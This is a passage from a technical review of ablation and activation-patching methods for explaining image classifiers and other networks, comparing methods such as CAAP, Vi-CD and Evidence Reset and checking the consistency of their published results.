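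Under the group null, each block still responds to its disturbed input and adds its own output to the stream, whereas under the real ablation every block in the group outputs a constant, so none can compensate for the others. The large difference suggests that the blocks are partly redundant, and that when one is missing, the others supply much of what it would have contributed. If so, ablating one block at a time understates how much each contributes, just as covering one of two dogs in a photograph leaves the prediction unchanged.

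The same comparison for pairs of blocks gave weaker evidence. Of the 66 possible pairs in MambaVision-T, nine did significantly more damage together than separately. All nine were pairs of the same type, although 36 of the 66 were mixed. But when Kousar and Zia tested the four strongest pairs against aligned nulls, only the first two attention layers of the third stage still stood out. For the other three pairs, two aligned disturbances of that size were enough to explain the result. They conclude that a researcher should attribute importance in this model to groups of same-type blocks.

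### Backups and counterweights

A residual network can tolerate losing single blocks because the residual stream carries information around them. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) describes such a network as a collection of many paths, since a signal can pass through or bypass each block. With 54 blocks there are 2^54 paths, and deleting 10 blocks leaves 2^44. In the deletion experiment, the error rose smoothly with the number of blocks removed and was still only around 0.2 after ten.

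Researchers have identified specific backup components in language models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the correct name. Removing all three reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from an initial 2.57, because eight other heads took over. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

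Gong and colleagues looked for backup heads by measuring how much more each head matters once the main heads are removed. This measure identified the known backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then removed other sets of three heads, matched to the main heads in depth, in the damage their removal caused and in how far it moved the output. With these sets, the score fell to 0.40. The backups therefore responded to the loss of those particular heads rather than to a disturbance of that size. The group nulls in MambaVision test the same distinction.

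*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that apparent compensation after an ablation often comes from a counterweight, a later component that always opposes the earlier one, rather than from a backup. Suppose an early neuron adds 4 to the score of the correct answer, and a later neuron always subtracts half of whatever the early one adds, leaving a net contribution of 2. Removing the early neuron also removes the opposition, so the score falls by 2 instead of 4. The later neuron seems to have repaired half of the damage, although it is following the same rule as before.

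They tested this on four language models that judged statements true or false. They weakened or reversed the main neurons' signal in steps instead of deleting the neurons. The response of a backup that switches on should stay flat at first and then jump, while that of a counterweight should change in proportion to the signal. Of the 81 later components they could test, 68 had a reliable proportional response, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. On this view, zero, mean and resample ablation all leave the size of the disturbance uncontrolled, because each changes the signal by a different amount on each input.

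Counterweights would also make joint removal more harmful than the separate removals combined. In the example, removing both neurons lowers the score by 2, even though the separate effects sum to zero: removing the early neuron lowers the score by 2 and removing the later one raises it by 2. Removing a pure counterweight should improve accuracy, but every single-block ablation in MambaVision-T reduced it. Redundancy therefore seems the more likely explanation there, although a block could be both redundant and a counterweight.

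### A protocol for ablation experiments

Kousar and Zia turn their tests into a checklist:

1. Compute the replacement averages from the kind of images under test. At a resolution of 384 pixels, averages from 224-pixel images hid a pooled content effect of 0.23 points.
2. Ablate each block and compare the result with the intact model on the same images.
3. Run two kinds of size-matched null, with several random draws of each.
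4. Plot the damage against the size of the disturbance to find fragile positions.
5. Set a margin in advance for what counts as no content effect, and scale the effects by the damage.
6. Report accuracy, log-probability and the rank of the correct class.
7. Ablate groups and neighbouring pairs, and compare them with aligned nulls.
8. To test a mechanism inside the blocks, freeze it in all of them at once, and check the code on a model that is known to need that mechanism.

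Removing the first attention layer in MambaVision-T's third stage lowered the score by 1.13 points, the most of any block, so it would rank as the most important block in an ordinary ablation study. The shuffled null lowered the score slightly more, by 1.29 points. The layer's contribution became visible only when it was removed along with the other attention layers.

The eighth step concerns how Mamba mixers adjust their internal settings to each image. Fixing all of these settings in all six mixers, so that they no longer depended on the image, lowered performance by 0.79 points, a fifth of the mixers' joint contribution. Fixing them in only one mixer lowered it by at most 0.23 points, which on its own would suggest that the adjustment hardly matters. The same code destroyed a language model's ability to copy a sequence, which requires this adjustment, so the code can detect the adjustment's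 role where a model depends on it.

The checklist assumes that the code removes the intended component, which isn't always true. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that was meant to zero one attention head at a time in GPT-2 small. It zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed all the heads, so it removed part of every head's contribution. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with those from a corrected version, and the two versions' lists of the five most important heads didn't overlap.

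Huang also chose the five heads on one half of the data and measured their effect on the other half. Choosing the largest of 144 noisy scores and reporting those same scores would exaggerate the effect. The five heads still had a much larger effect than random heads from the same layers, but it was unclear whether they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic, and the evidence weakened in a larger rerun. Comparing a head with others in its layer controls for depth but not for the size of the disturbance, since a head with a larger or more variable output would also stand out.

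## Scoring image patches by transplanting their activations

Replacing activations can also show which regions of an image a network uses. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) propose CAAP, a method for vision transformers, in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*. It copies the activations for one part of a photograph into a run on a blank image and measures how strongly the network then predicts the photograph's class.

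CAAP is an alternative to masking pixels. Deletion gives redundant patches scores that are too low, as in the photograph with two dogs. Inserting a patch into a blank image avoids this, but an almost empty image is out of distribution, and the patch loses its surroundings. In the photograph, the network can combine a square of brown fur with the ears and snout nearby, but it can't do this when the rest of the image is blank. CAAP also inserts patches into a blank image, but inside the network, after the patch's token has taken in some of that context.

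### Copying a patch into a blank run

To score the patches of a photograph for the class "dog", CAAP takes these steps:

1. Run the network on the photograph and on a plain white image, and save the activations of all tokens at every layer.
2. Choose a patch and take the 3-by-3 block of patches centred on it.
3. In the white image's run, replace this block's tokens with the photograph's tokens, from the first layer to about two thirds of the way through the network. All other patch tokens keep their values from the white image.
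4. Recompute the class token layer by layer, so that it attends to this mixture. After the last replaced layer, let the block's tokens pass through the remaining layers as usual.
5. Record the probability of "dog" as the patch's score, and repeat for every patch.

In a network with 24 layers and 196 patches, this means replacing nine patch tokens in 16 layers, while the other 187 come from the white image.

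Running the network once per patch would be slow, so Izadi and colleagues give every patch its own class token and process these tokens together. Each class token can attend to the photograph's tokens inside its own block and to the white image's tokens everywhere else, but not to other class tokens. The whole map then takes one run on the photograph and one run with many class tokens. Pixel masking can't use this shortcut, because every masked image produces a different set of patch tokens.

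Izadi and colleagues state that the shortcut gives exactly the same map as separate runs, which is true as long as the patch tokens are fixed copies. But in the fourth step, the block's tokens change again in the last third of the network, and most patches belong to nine overlapping blocks, each of which would change them differently. As described, the shortcut updates only the class tokens, so the two versions may differ slightly in the last layers.

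### Layers, neighbours and the blank image

The choice of layers is a compromise, because tokens from the first few layers contain mostly simple features and little evidence about the class, while tokens from the last layers contain more evidence but it is less clear which region it came from. Izadi and colleagues measured how much patches on an object attend to the rest of the object and to other regions. The difference grew in the early layers, peaked around the middle and then shrank as attention to the background increased.

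When they varied the last replaced layer in four models, the deletion and insertion scores were best at intermediate depths. They chose this setting using the same images as in the main comparison, which may favour CAAP. Any advantage is probably small, because the scores, especially insertion, changed little over a broad range of layers.

Copying a single token gave worse results than copying a 3-by-3 block, a 5-by-5 block, or the patch with its four direct neighbours. The deletion and insertion scores were similar whether the blank image was black, white, the dataset's mean colour, noise or blurred noise.

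### Results on four large transformers

Izadi and colleagues compared CAAP with ten other methods on ImageNet photographs. The table shows each method's insertion score minus its deletion score, both out of 100, and a higher difference is better. ViT-CX builds its maps from patch embeddings, TAM traces attention through the layers, and Libra IxG+ multiplies activations by corrected gradients.

| Method | ViT-L/16 | CLIP-L/14 | DINOv2-L/14 | DeiT3-L/16 |
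|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 16.30 | 23.26 | 18.45 | 12.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 21.40 | 26.46 | 26.65 | 30.37 |
| ViT-CX | 22.79 | 19.38 | 28.51 | 20.43 |
| TAM | 19.71 | 27.44 | 22.68 | 31.90 |
| Libra IxG+ | 19.22 | 30.97 | 14.18 | 35.77 |
| CAAP | 30.75 | 41.52 | 36.98 | 33.28 |

CAAP had the best deletion score on all four models and led the combined measure by 8 to 11 points on three of them. On the fourth, DeiT3, Libra IxG+ beat CAAP on the combined measure and on insertion, where it scored 69.49 to CAAP's 64.84. Three other methods also beat CAAP on insertion. CAAP did not always lead on other datasets either. On ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult photographs, RISE scored 23.13 to CAAP's 20.33 with a smaller transformer.

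Izadi and colleagues also checked how often each map's highest-scoring point fell on the object. With CAAP, it did in 73 to 83 per cent of images on three models, at least 12 percentage points more than with any other method. On DINOv2, the figure was 41 per cent for CAAP and 45 per cent for ViT-CX. CAAP's percentages are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests a sample of 128 images, so the difference on DINOv2 would be only five images. Petsiuk and colleagues' objection to judging maps by the object's outline also applies here.

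### How much do activations add over pixels?

The most informative comparison uses the same 3-by-3 blocks but changes only pixels. Pixel insertion pastes a block of the photograph into a blank image and records the class score. Pixel deletion removes the block from the photograph.

| Method | ViT-L/16 | CLIP-L/14 | DINOv2-L/14 | DeiT3-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel deletion | 10.86 | 11.98 | 20.36 | 18.79 |
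| Pixel insertion | 13.88 | 31.47 | 29.62 | 31.17 |
| CAAP | 30.75 | 41.52 | 36.98 | 33.28 |

The pixel insertion figures here are the published insertion scores minus the published deletion scores. Izadi and colleagues list lower values for this difference (10.63, 14.93, 19.59 and 22.16). Those values don't match the insertion and deletion scores they report, so at least one of their columns contains an error.

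If the separate scores are right, pixel insertion alone does about as well as the best of the ten other methods on CLIP and DINOv2. CAAP beats pixel insertion by 17 points on ViT-L, 10 on CLIP, 7 on DINOv2 and only 2 on DeiT3. Much of CAAP's lead over earlier methods may therefore come from inserting blocks into a blank image, a procedure the CAAP paper criticises.

On four convolutional networks, CAAP scored between 42.1 and 49.2, but pixel deletion was at most 2.2 points behind. Izadi and colleagues suggest that intervention methods work less well on these networks because they handle unusual inputs poorly. CAAP's insertion scores were indeed mostly lower here than on the transformers, but its combined scores were higher.

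### Masking pixels to test an alternative to masking

Izadi and colleagues reject pixel masking as a way to make maps, but they evaluate the maps with deletion and insertion scores, which also require masking pixels. CAAP's good results could therefore partly reflect how the classifier responds to the masks.

The smoothness of CAAP's maps may also contribute to its results. The blocks for two side-by-side patches share six of their nine tokens, so the patches tend to get similar scores and the map is smooth. In Song and colleagues' tests, smoothing alone nearly always improved a map's ROAR and ROAD scores. Single-token copying may have done worse partly because its maps were rougher. Smoothness does not explain CAAP's lead over pixel insertion as easily, because pixel insertion uses the same blocks. Applying the same smoothing to the maps from the other ten methods would make CAAP's comparison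 with them fairer.

### Evidence that works only in combination

CAAP tests whether a block's activations are sufficient to produce the class in an otherwise blank run. The reverse experiment would copy blank activations into the photograph's run and test whether the block is necessary. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two results differ by an interaction term:

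`interaction = f(photo) - f(photo without block) - f(blank with block) + f(blank)`

In the examples below, the removal effect is the drop caused by removing the block's activations from the photograph's run, and the insertion effect is the rise caused by inserting them into the blank run.

| Example | Photo | Photo without block | Blank with block | Blank | Removal effect | Insertion effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
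| Either of two dogs is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Face and body are both needed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The interaction is −0.8 in the first example and +0.8 in the second. CAAP scores each redundant dog as important, which deletion would not do. But it misses the importance of a face that matters only when the body is also visible, unless the face's tokens already contain enough information about the body.

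Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction can be larger when the two runs' activations are further apart. They also measured the disagreement in language models by ranking attention heads both ways. In GPT-2 small, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the paired sentences differed by one word, but 0.509 on the name-completion task when the second sentence contained different names. Some heads that help detect a repeated name scored almost zero when their activations were inserted into a run on a sentence without one, because the heads they work with had nothing to detect. A photograph and a white image differ almost everywhere, so the disagreement could be large for CAAP, although this evidence comes from text models.

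### A run that belongs to neither image

Picard and colleagues found that a classifier may confidently predict a particular class for a blank image, so a blank image is not a neutral starting point. For a fixed class, the blank image's score adds the same amount to every patch's score and doesn't change their ranking. But the classifier may still respond to the inserted block differently than it would in a normal scene. Five blank images gave similar results, so one colour is unlikely to be responsible, but none of the five contains a scene.

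Researchers have tried other reference images. In an example with a dog and a cat, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) replaces each patch with its average colour, which leaves a coarse version of the scene, and checks that this image is neutral towards the class to within 0.01 on the logit scale. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough random noise to all the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time. Both papers confirm that the reference contains little of the relevant evidence, but neither reference is an ordinary photograph.

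Mixing the two runs can also put the network out of distribution, as resampling can. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it lies 1.41 from the centre. They prove that such mixtures eventually leave the natural region for almost any shape of region.

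Leaving that region is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if the mixture produces the expected answer through a pathway that ordinary images never activate. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that CAAP's mixed runs don't follow the usual distribution of activations, but argue that this doesn't hurt performance in practice and that vision transformers seem to tolerate it. A high class score doesn't show that the mixture is harmless, however, because an unnatural pathway could also produce one.

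Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in language models that stayed inactive on all normal test sentences. Interventions often produced the right answer through these pathways, and measuring how far an activation lay from the nearest natural one did not reliably identify such cases. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, they found almost no sign that successful interventions relied on abnormal activity in individual units, but a constrained search in Qwen2.5-7B found possible cases. Liu and Chen's sentence pairs differed in only one respect, such as singular or plural, so the low rate in GPT-2 and Pythia may not carry over to a mixture of a photograph and a blank image.

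### Whose evidence does a patch token carry?

Each token can take in information from other patches many times before CAAP stops copying. *SAP-ViT* (2026) warns against treating a patch's final token as a description of that patch alone, and adds a separate module to estimate which other patches contributed to it. CAAP reduces this problem by stopping earlier, but doesn't remove it.

When a researcher pastes a block's pixels into a white image, the block's tokens can draw only on the block and the white surroundings. CAAP's tokens have also attended to the rest of the photograph, so some of its lead over pixel insertion may come from class evidence elsewhere that the map assigns to the block. If a network stores global information in the tokens for empty sky, CAAP could even rate the sky as important. Researchers could test this directly by changing a distant part of the photograph and checking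 whether the block's score changes.

### References with the object painted out

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, use a more realistic reference. Their method, Vi-CD, looks for a circuit, which is a small set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that is enough to recognise a class. They pair each photograph with a copy in which an inpainting model has filled in the place of the object, and then test the connections in turn:

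1. Replace what one component sends to another with what it sends on the inpainted copy.
2. If the score for the class barely changes, leave that connection out of the circuit and keep the replacement in place. Otherwise, restore the original.
3. Repeat for the other connections, then measure accuracy when only the circuit carries activations from the original photograph.

On the vision transformer ViT-B, Vi-CD found circuits that kept almost all of the model's accuracy with fewer than 10 per cent of its connections. EAP-IG, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients, needed about ten times as many connections for comparable accuracy. Part of Vi-CD's advantage is expected, because it selects connections using the same replacements as the final test. Circuits for the same class varied between samples of images, with Jaccard similarities of 0.6 to 0.8.

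The inpainted copies come from *ForAug*, a dataset by Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025). They cut out each object with a segmentation model and created up to three versions of the background. They then used six classifiers to help choose a version in which the cut-out object supported the class and the background did not. They also discarded backgrounds that were at least 80 per cent inpainted because these tended to look synthetic.

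Żukowska and colleagues go too far in concluding that a loss of accuracy reflects missing evidence for the class, not a shift away from ordinary images. The inpainted copy resembles a photograph more than a white image does, but Vi-CD still combines activations from two runs. Inpainting also does not remove all the evidence, since *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that ImageNet backgrounds still contained cues to the label afterward.

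Replacing activations instead of pixels can't correct flaws in the reference image, because the network computes the replacement activations from that image. If the inpainting model redraws part of a dog or leaves a visible outline, the replacement activations can contain evidence of the dog or the outline.

Even a perfect reference limits what the experiment can find. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that the altered input essentially defines the task in activation patching, because only differences between the two inputs can have an effect. Żukowska and colleagues keep the background in both images so that connections carrying only background information have no effect. They see this as an advantage because it directs the search towards the object.

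Vi-CD's inpainted images would not expose a classifier that recognises huskies only by the snow. The snow appears in both the original and the inpainted image, so the classifier predicts "husky" for both. Vi-CD could replace every connection without changing the prediction, and would end with an empty circuit and perfect accuracy. CAAP's white image contains no snow, so CAAP could give the snow a high score. In the experiments on the CLIP model, however, random circuits and other weak ones had low accuracy, so the inpainted images were generally not enough to produce the correct class.

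Researchers can also use Vi-CD to study a different question by changing the image pair. Żukowska and colleagues studied attacks that mislead CLIP by adding a written word to a photograph, so they paired the same photograph with and without the word. They then suppressed the word's signal along the resulting circuits. For large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent, while accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent. Suppressing signals along random connections reduced the success rate much less.

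## Removing the same content from the pixels and from the layers

Inpainting removes an object from a photograph's pixels, and copying activations from a run on the inpainted photograph removes the object inside the network. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) compared the two by removing the same cue from an image and then from each layer in turn.

### Image pairs that differ in one cue

They used two datasets of composite photographs in which the surroundings help predict the class. In Waterbirds, each image is a cut-out bird on a photograph of land or water, and the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training images, 95 per cent of the birds in each class have the matching background. In UrbanCars, each image combines a car, a background and another object. The classes are urban and country cars, and the background and the object each match the car's class with probability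 0.95.

Since the images consist of separate parts, Wang and Lu could change one cue and leave every other pixel alone. They replaced a background with one of the opposite type, or removed an object by restoring the background behind it. They kept only the pairs in which the change lowered the predicted class's score (logit) by at least 0.5, so every cue in the experiment affected the classifier's output. About half of the candidates met this threshold.

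These altered images contain no grey squares, but the edits do more than remove content. Replacing water with land removes evidence for "waterbird" and also adds evidence for "landbird". Removing the object from an UrbanCars image adds no evidence for the other class, but the result differs from the training images, which all contained such an object.

Wang and Lu fine-tuned two classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, on each dataset. They applied activation patching to every pair, one layer at a time. They copied the altered image's activations at the cue's position into the original image's run and recorded the score of the originally predicted class. Each test started from the unchanged runs.

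The experiment covered 17 layers in ResNet-50 and 13 in ViT-B/16. In the transformer, a patch token was replaced if the cue filled at least a quarter of its square. The class token always kept its original value.

### Locality and withdrawability

Wang and Lu calculate two scores at each layer. Locality measures how much of the difference between the two runs lies at the cue's own position:

`locality = difference inside the cue's region / difference at all positions`

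The difference at a position is the length of the vector separating the two activations. The total includes the class token.

Withdrawability compares the effect of replacing activations with the effect of changing the image:

`withdrawability = (original score - score after replacement) / (original score - reference score)`

A value of 1 means the replacement lowers the class score as much as removing the cue from the image does, and 0 means it leaves the score unchanged.

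At the pixel level, withdrawability is exactly 1. The original and reference images differ only inside the mask, so replacing the pixels there turns the original into the reference, and both differences in the formula are the same. Locality is also 1 for the same reason. Pixel removal and activation replacement are therefore the same intervention at the pixel level.

Removing the cue from the pixels and removing it from the layers are still almost the same at the transformer's first patch tokens, before any attention. The only exceptions are patches at the edge of the cue that are less than a quarter covered, because these keep their original content. After the first attention step, other tokens also contain information about the cue, and replacing the cue's own tokens can't remove it.

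In this invented example, a transformer gives "urban car" a score of 6 for a photograph of a car next to a stop sign and a score of 2 for the same photograph without the sign.

| Place of replacement | Difference inside the sign's region | Difference elsewhere | Locality | Score for "urban car" | Withdrawability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| After block 4 | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 2.4 | 0.90 |
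| After block 6 | 12 | 18 | 0.40 | 3.2 | 0.70 |
| After block 8 | 10 | 30 | 0.25 | 5.4 | 0.15 |
| After block 12 | 10 | 40 | 0.20 | 6.0 | 0.00 |

After block 6, most of the difference lies outside the sign's region, but replacing the sign's tokens still has 70 per cent of the effect of removing the sign from the photograph, so later blocks evidently depend on those tokens. After block 8, the sign's influence on the prediction has mostly moved to other tokens.

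The zero in the last row follows from the network's design. A standard ViT-B/16 predicts from the class token, and there is no attention step after the last block to carry information from the patch tokens to the class token, so withdrawability at that point is zero for any region of any image.

### Where local replacement stops working

Wang and Lu use the term "lock-in" for a lasting loss of local control. It begins at the first of three consecutive layers where withdrawability is 0.2 or less. They say locality has declined once it stays at or below half its initial value for two consecutive layers. Depth runs from 0 at the earliest layer they tested to 1 at the last.

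| Dataset and network | Locality declines before lock-in | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 |

For ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds, the median depth is about the seventh of the 12 blocks. The depth varied considerably between images, and the middle half of the pairs ranged from 0.50 to 0.65.

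The order of the two declines depends partly on the thresholds. Locality counts as declining once it has fallen by half, but withdrawability has to fall by four fifths, so locality would decline first even if both fell at the same rate. Wang and Lu tried withdrawability thresholds from 0.1 to 0.3, and locality declined first in about 84 per cent of pairs at each threshold. They didn't try 0.5, which would match the rule for locality. The percentages leave out pairs in which only one of the declines occurred.

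Locality is harder to interpret for backgrounds than for small objects. If a background covers three quarters of the image and the difference spreads evenly over all positions, locality is still about 0.75 and doesn't count as having declined.

In a transformer that classifies from the class token, withdrawability must eventually reach zero, so the informative result is how early it falls. ResNet-50 has no class token. It averages each feature over all positions in its last grid and computes the class scores from these averages, so replacing activations in that grid can still change the prediction. When a background mask covers most of the grid, lock-in can last to the end only if the few positions on the bird account for at least 80 per cent of the change in the score. This result is surprising but possible, because late positions in ResNet-50 depend on a large part of the image.

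One of the published figures doesn't fit this account. Averaged over both datasets and both networks, 6.8 per cent of pairs kept a withdrawability above 0.2 at every layer. This can't happen in a transformer that classifies from the class token alone, and ResNet-50 had too few pairs without lock-in to account for all of these cases. Either the transformer also used its patch tokens for the prediction, or one of the figures is wrong.

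Several controls support the main pattern. Replacing a random region of the same size did not reproduce it, and neither did using a different background of the same type as the reference. Widening the replaced region delayed lock-in but did not prevent it, as expected if the cue's influence spreads first to nearby positions and then to more distant ones.

Wang and Lu also repeated the measurement with backgrounds chosen regardless of type. Across 2,312 pairs, the lock-in depths from the two kinds of reference had a rank correlation of 0.79, and in 60 per cent of pairs they differed by at most a tenth of the network's depth. The exact depth therefore depends on both the reference and the size of the region.

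### A late null result

Removing the stop sign from the photograph lowers the score from 6 to 2, but replacing the sign's tokens only after block 12 would have no effect. The late replacement shows only that the rest of the computation no longer depends on the tokens at that position. Earlier blocks may already have moved information about the sign to the class token or to other patches, so a researcher who ran only the late replacement could wrongly conclude that the sign does not affect the score.

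Wang and Lu selected pairs in which they had already confirmed that each cue affected the prediction. So whenever a late replacement had no effect, it was on a region that the classifier had used.

Replacing activations in early layers can also have little lasting effect, for a different reason. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) swapped the part of a transformer's activations that encodes distance from the camera, and measured how much of the change remained one layer later. After a swap in layer 1, 12 per cent remained; after a swap in layer 8, 76 per cent did. Later blocks partly overwrote the swapped signal and recomputed it from the rest of the activation. Wang and Lu replace whole activations, so the network has less to rebuild from at that position, though it could still recover information from other positions.

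### What a patch token stands for

Before the first attention step, a patch token contains information about one square of the image. How far this holds in later layers seems to depend on the model. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), tokens away from the image's edge remained most similar to their own patch even in the higher layers. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also finds that patch tokens stay local deep in the network, but suggests that the last layer spreads information across all of them. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026), however, cites earlier evidence of a severe loss of locality in patch tokens.

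Training also affects how much late patch tokens reveal about the object. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* found that classifiers trained on single late patch tokens identified the object well if the model averaged its patch tokens to make predictions, but poorly if it used a class token. *SAP-ViT* also makes its predictions from the final patch tokens, so replacing one of them can change the output, whereas in a standard ViT-B/16 it can't.

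A token's similarity to its patch doesn't show whether later layers use the token. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) separately measured what tokens contain and whether later layers use them. They fine-tuned a vision transformer to count black shapes on an empty background. Each image had one to ten squares or rectangles, and each shape filled whole patches. The network counted them correctly in every test image.

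Huang and Chang paired an image of two shapes with a copy that lacked one of them, and patched tokens between the two runs in both directions. The effect depended on the layer:

- **Early layers:** patching the tokens at the missing shape's position changed the count. Copying the shape into the one-shape run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying the empty patches into the two-shape run changed it from 2 to 1.
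- **Middle layers:** patching the token of the shape that was present in both images changed the count to that of the source image.
- **Final layers:** only patching the class token changed the count.

They also trained linear classifiers to predict the total count from a single token. Accuracy exceeded 90 per cent only in the final layers for shape tokens, and by the middle layers for the class token. In both cases, patching the token in those layers had no effect. The registers in DINO models also contained information that the network did not use.

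The middle-layer result suggests that attribution maps based on patching may credit the wrong patch. Both images contained the same shape at the same position, so the difference in that shape's token must have come from the other shape. CAAP copies tokens from the middle layers, so it could make this error.

Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still moving count information from the shape tokens to the class token. This would explain why changing the class token at that stage has no lasting effect. They call the explanation preliminary.

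With more shapes, patching moved the answer in the right direction but not all the way. In one test, copying a rectangle's token from an image of four shapes into a run on an image of the rectangle alone raised the answer from 1 to 2 in layers 7 to 9, but left it at 1 in the last three layers. A patch token can't affect the answer after the last layer, but here the effect disappeared while later attention steps could still read the token.

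Huang and Chang found the same patterns in 20 pairs of images, but they tested only one small network on very simple pictures. A linear classifier's low accuracy also doesn't prove that a token lacks the information, because the network could encode it nonlinearly.

### A trained reset compared with pixel removal

Wang and Lu also tested whether changing activations corrects a biased classifier better than editing the image. Their method, Evidence Reset, adds two small trained networks to the classifier without changing its weights. The first takes the image and the cue's mask and selects which layer to change, if any. The second fills in the cue's activations at that layer from the surrounding ones, much as an inpainting model fills in pixels.

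The table shows averages over ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy for any combination of class and cues, such as waterbirds on land. Matching-cue accuracy is the accuracy on images whose cues agree with the class. The cue residual is 0 if the prediction is the same as the reference image's prediction, and 1 if it is no closer to the reference image's prediction than the original prediction was.

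| Dataset and treatment | Worst-group accuracy | Matching-cue accuracy | Cue residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, no correction | 75.8% | 98.1% | 0.89 |
| Waterbirds, cue removed from the image | 85.7% | 93.0% | 0.36 |
| Waterbirds, Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 97.2% | 0.14 |
| UrbanCars, no correction | 47.7% | 98.3% | 0.92 |
| UrbanCars, cue removed from the image | 63.8% | 90.7% | 0.41 |
| UrbanCars, Evidence Reset | 77.3% | 96.5% | 0.17 |

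Evidence Reset did better on every measure. Wang and Lu conclude that removing a cue from the input is not equivalent to resetting its influence at a suitable layer.

However, training confounds this comparison between pixels and activations. The reset network has two to four million parameters and learns from the reference images and the correct class labels, so it could raise accuracy by learning to emphasise the bird or the car as well as by removing the cue. The layer selector is also trained, whereas editing the image involves no comparable training. A fairer test would train an inpainting network on the same labels and targets and apply it to the pixels.

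If the edited image were the reference image, its prediction would match the reference prediction and the residual would be 0. The residuals are 0.36 and 0.41, so the two images must differ, but Wang and Lu don't explain how. By the same definition, the uncorrected classifier should have a residual of 1, but the table lists 0.89 and 0.92.

They also used the reset network to check whether lock-in marks a real boundary. When they applied it at every layer, the best result came before lock-in for 83 to 91 per cent of images. But they had trained the network only on layers before each image's lock-in, which may partly explain its weaker results at later layers.

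In a separate experiment, Wang and Lu replaced the cue's activations without using the trained networks. They used separate validation images to choose one layer for each combination of replacement value, dataset and classifier. Averaged over both datasets and both classifiers, the residual was 0.47 with zeros, 0.38 with means and 0.19 with activations from the reference run. Worst-group accuracy was 78.8, 80.6 and 84.2 per cent respectively.

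This is the expected order if zeros disturb the network most, but the test also favours the reference activations because they come from the same run as the target prediction. For backgrounds, that run also contains the opposite cue, which neither zeros nor an average can reproduce.

The same experiment included LEACE, a method that edits activations so that no linear classifier can extract a chosen attribute from them. Applying it at the cue's position reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the cue from 92.4 to 50.9 per cent, where 50 is chance. The residual was still 0.28. Some of this may again be due to the target, because erasing a water background doesn't turn it into land. The network may also still be using information about the cue that a linear classifier can't extract.

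### Masking a camera in a robot policy

*FlexWAM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compares pixel masking with attention masking in a network that controls a robot from three camera views. The network learns how much weight to give each camera at each moment. To guide this learning, Xu and colleagues mask one camera at a time during training and measure how much the error in the predicted movements increases.

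Pixel masking removes one camera's images and recomputes all the visual features. Attention masking keeps the visual features but blocks the part of the network that predicts movements from attending to that camera's tokens. The difference matters because earlier layers exchange information between cameras. Suppose only the wrist camera shows the hole for a peg, and an earlier layer has passed the hole's position to the side camera's tokens. Attention masking leaves that copy in place, so the wrist camera may seem unimportant. Pixel masking removes the information before the cameras can share it, but it may also give the network unfamiliar visual features.

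The table shows how often the robot succeeded after training with each kind of masking, and how long one round of importance estimates took.

| Masking during training | Conveyor sorting | Peg insertion | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 85% | 85% | 494 ms |
| Attention | 86% | 95% | 225 ms |

The conveyor test used 100 blocks and the peg test 20 trials, so the differences are one block and two insertions. Differences this small don't show that either method trains a better robot. The success rates also don't show which method estimates a camera's importance more accurately, because the estimates are only one part of the training.

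Attention masking is faster because it runs the visual part of the network once and then repeats only the movement prediction, while pixel masking repeats both. It also suits this purpose because the learned camera weights act on the same attention step that it blocks. Pixel masking is the more relevant test of whether the robot needs a camera at all, since a robot without that camera would have no features from it to share.

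## Whether a response to an unnatural image is evidence about the model

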